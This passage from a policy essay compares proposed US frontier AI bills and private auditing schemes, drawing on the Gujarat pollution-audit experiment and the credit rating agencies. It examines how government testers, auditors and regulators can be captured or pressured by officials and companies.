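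The law could also make officials explain their reasons when they overrule the testers. The Food and Drug Administration must publish its reviews of newly approved drugs, including disagreements among its staff and how it resolved them. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran its biologics centre, widened the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, against the advice of his reviewers. The agency published his reasons alongside their objections, so doctors could weigh both. Britain does something similar for public spending: a department's top civil servant can demand a written instruction from the minister. One did so in 2015 over a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company, which collapsed within weeks of ministers giving the instruction.

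Requiring written reasons makes a decision traceable, and an official who expects to sign an explanation may hesitate before doing a favour. But as both cases show, the requirement does not stop a determined official. An official can also avoid it by pressing the testers to soften a draft, so that no disagreement is recorded, or by not ordering the test. The law would therefore also have to say which models the centre must test and require it to keep the testers' first conclusions.

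### Three frontier AI bills

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers but would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also set federal safety standards, make developers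 liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and let the regulator limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

The bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, every model goes through, which helps a company that wants a favour. Under the MONITOR Act, models stay off the market, so an official can extract something from a company by not acting on its application. The SAFE AI Act gives testers the best access of the three, but they would work for a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

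The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets detailed limits on the government's power to suspend AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If this had been law in June 2026, the government could not easily have used export controls against Mythos and Fable.

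These rules protect a company out of favour by letting it challenge an order. They give the public much weaker protection from a company in favour, because nobody can challenge the secretary's decision not to issue one. The bill does require a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A simple addition would require the secretary to send Congress written reasons for declining a referral, to create a record of inaction as well.

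Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on a similar scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has good reason to want these powers kept narrow, given how the government treated it in 2026, but it also profits from the limits.

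None of this is close to becoming law. By September, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed a House committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three frontier bills will lapse in early January, when the new Congress meets, unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

### Private auditors and the Gujarat experiment

Since *Trump v. Slaughter* put federal regulators under the president's control, some reformers have looked for testers outside the government. Wilf-Townsend argues that a president cannot summarily dismiss a private auditor's managers, and that an auditor's own findings would help the public judge an official's claims about a model. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to enact a law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Connecticut has created a pilot programme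 in which state-approved organisations assess AI systems. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models directly. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the provision is held up in negotiations between the two chambers and will lapse on 5 January 2027 if they do not agree. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

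Auditors can lose their independence when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in polluting industries had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment they ran there from 2009 with the state's pollution regulator. They changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

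Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements indicated that 59 per cent did, so auditors had reported at most about one offender in eight. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories they inspected then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

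Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fees or the checks. But a simple formula helps to explain why the package worked:

gain from a lenient report = fees the auditor keeps − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company pays an auditor $10 million a year and would keep it for five more years after a friendly report. If the auditor is lenient, it has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $200 million in business. Leniency then brings in $50 million in fees, minus an expected loss of $20 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If a public body assigns auditors at random each year, the company cannot reward leniency with more work, and the auditor is left with only the expected loss of $20 million. Repeat measurements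 increase that loss by raising the chance of exposure.

AI will be harder to audit than smokestack emissions. An engineer can check a reading by putting a second probe in the chimney, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so two honest auditors might disagree. Random assignment of auditors also requires enough competent auditors, and few people outside the companies have the skills. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry.

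### Credit ratings and captured auditors

Bond rating agencies show what can happen when a government relies on auditors that companies pay. Investors originally bought the ratings. In the early 1970s the main agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and in 1975 the SEC started to use ratings from a few recognised agencies in its own rules. An issuer unhappy with one agency could then take its next bond to another. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's (S&P) in the years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. S&P's ratings rose to match once it also charged issuers.

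Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. It eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those that received the top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, a mistake many investors shared. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to the riskiest kinds of security, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final law replaced this plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

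The White House's deadline for hiring auditors leaves AI companies free to choose them, as bond issuers chose rating agencies. Anthropic's draft would let the companies pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That condition is too weak, because the Gujarat factories did not need to tie an auditor's fee to the result when they could hire a different auditor the next year. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further. It would forbid a company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and require verifiers to report where their money comes from. It would also ask Congress's audit office to report each year on the verifiers' independence, but the company would still choose its own auditor.

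Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government license several competing private certifiers. AI companies could volunteer for certification in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Competition might produce better tests, but it did not keep the credit rating agencies rigorous. If every certificate brings the same legal protection, a company has reason to pick the easiest certifier, so the scheme depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

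The power to cancel licences again gives the president a way to influence verifiers. The July text requires the Commerce Department's new under secretary to cancel a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe, or if technology makes its methods obsolete. An official could misuse those grounds to punish a verifier that had embarrassed a favoured company. When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its mortgage ratings, S&P called the suit retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt. It settled for $1.375 billion in 2015 and conceded that it had found no evidence of retaliation. The charge was easy to make because an auditor that depends on a government licence has reason to fear the government. Long licences, a hearing before cancellation and published reasons would reduce that fear, but they would also make a bad auditor harder to remove.

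### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) examines and disciplines American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. The SEC supervises it and approves its rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Nguyen and colleagues report that companies would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

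Fees would protect the body from a president's budget cuts and let it pay salaries that a government laboratory can't match, but it might serve its members' interests. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues describe concerns about "composition drift", in which public members gradually come to share the industry's outlook.

The small number of AI companies makes withheld fees a greater threat. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could hurt it by withholding fees. If five AI companies shared the cost equally, each would control a fifth of the budget. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a single agreement to cover several years of funding and access to models, so that no company can quietly withdraw either. They also want money from neutral sources to pay for the standards, with the companies funding only shared testing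 tools.

The SEC supervises FINRA, and after *Slaughter* presidents can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so a president could press a FINRA-style AI body through the SEC. Courts may also require government supervision of such a body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body could publish its findings without waiting for the government, but an official whom the president can dismiss would probably make the final decision to bar a model.

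### Congress and the states

Congress could hire its own experts. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority cut its funding. In its last years the office cost roughly $20 million a year, about twice what Congress gave the testing centre for 2026, before allowing for inflation. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends reviving it, and notes that senators from both parties proposed this in 2023. A revived office could check a department's claims about a model, and no president could dismiss its staff. It would need Congress's subpoena power to see unreleased models. Congress has also closed the office once before, so a company could seek favour with Congress instead of the president.

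States can act without any federal official's consent, but most state attorneys general have no staff who can evaluate an AI model. *Asterisk* proposes a technical help service for them, based at the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is a poor place for it after *Slaughter*, because a president could dismiss the commissioners who ran it, and states might do better to pay for a shared laboratory themselves. *Asterisk* acknowledges that spreading authority slows good administrations as well as bad ones, and that some state experiments will be unwise.

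Staff at AI companies could also report dangers that officials prefer to ignore. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect workers who disclose a serious AI danger even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, but could go to federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. An unfriendly administration could therefore delay the case but not block it.

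### Channels against safeguards

| Channel | Caps and disclosure | Bar on givers with pending business | Court review | Contact logs | Protected or outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement of an official's own lawsuit | Only if the law counts it as a gift | Only if the law counts it as a gift | Yes, if extended to such suits | Show meetings, not payments | Keep findings public despite the favour |
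| Settlement of a government case | No | No | Exposes the terms, but cannot revive the case | Show who lobbied | Give judges evidence of the danger |
| Gift to a library or building | Yes | Yes | No | Show meetings with donors | Keep findings public despite the gift |
| Purchase from an official's family | Only if the law covers purchases | Only if the law covers purchases | No | Little | Keep findings public despite the purchase |
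| Sponsorship of an inauguration or event | Yes | Yes | No | Show meetings at the White House | Keep findings public despite the sponsorship |
| Payment that an official demands | Limit the sum | Gives the company a legal reason to refuse | Lets the company challenge the threat | Show some requests | Make it harder to trade on a test result |
| Advice from a trusted friend, without a gift | No | No | No | Only if they include calls | Record what the experts had advised |
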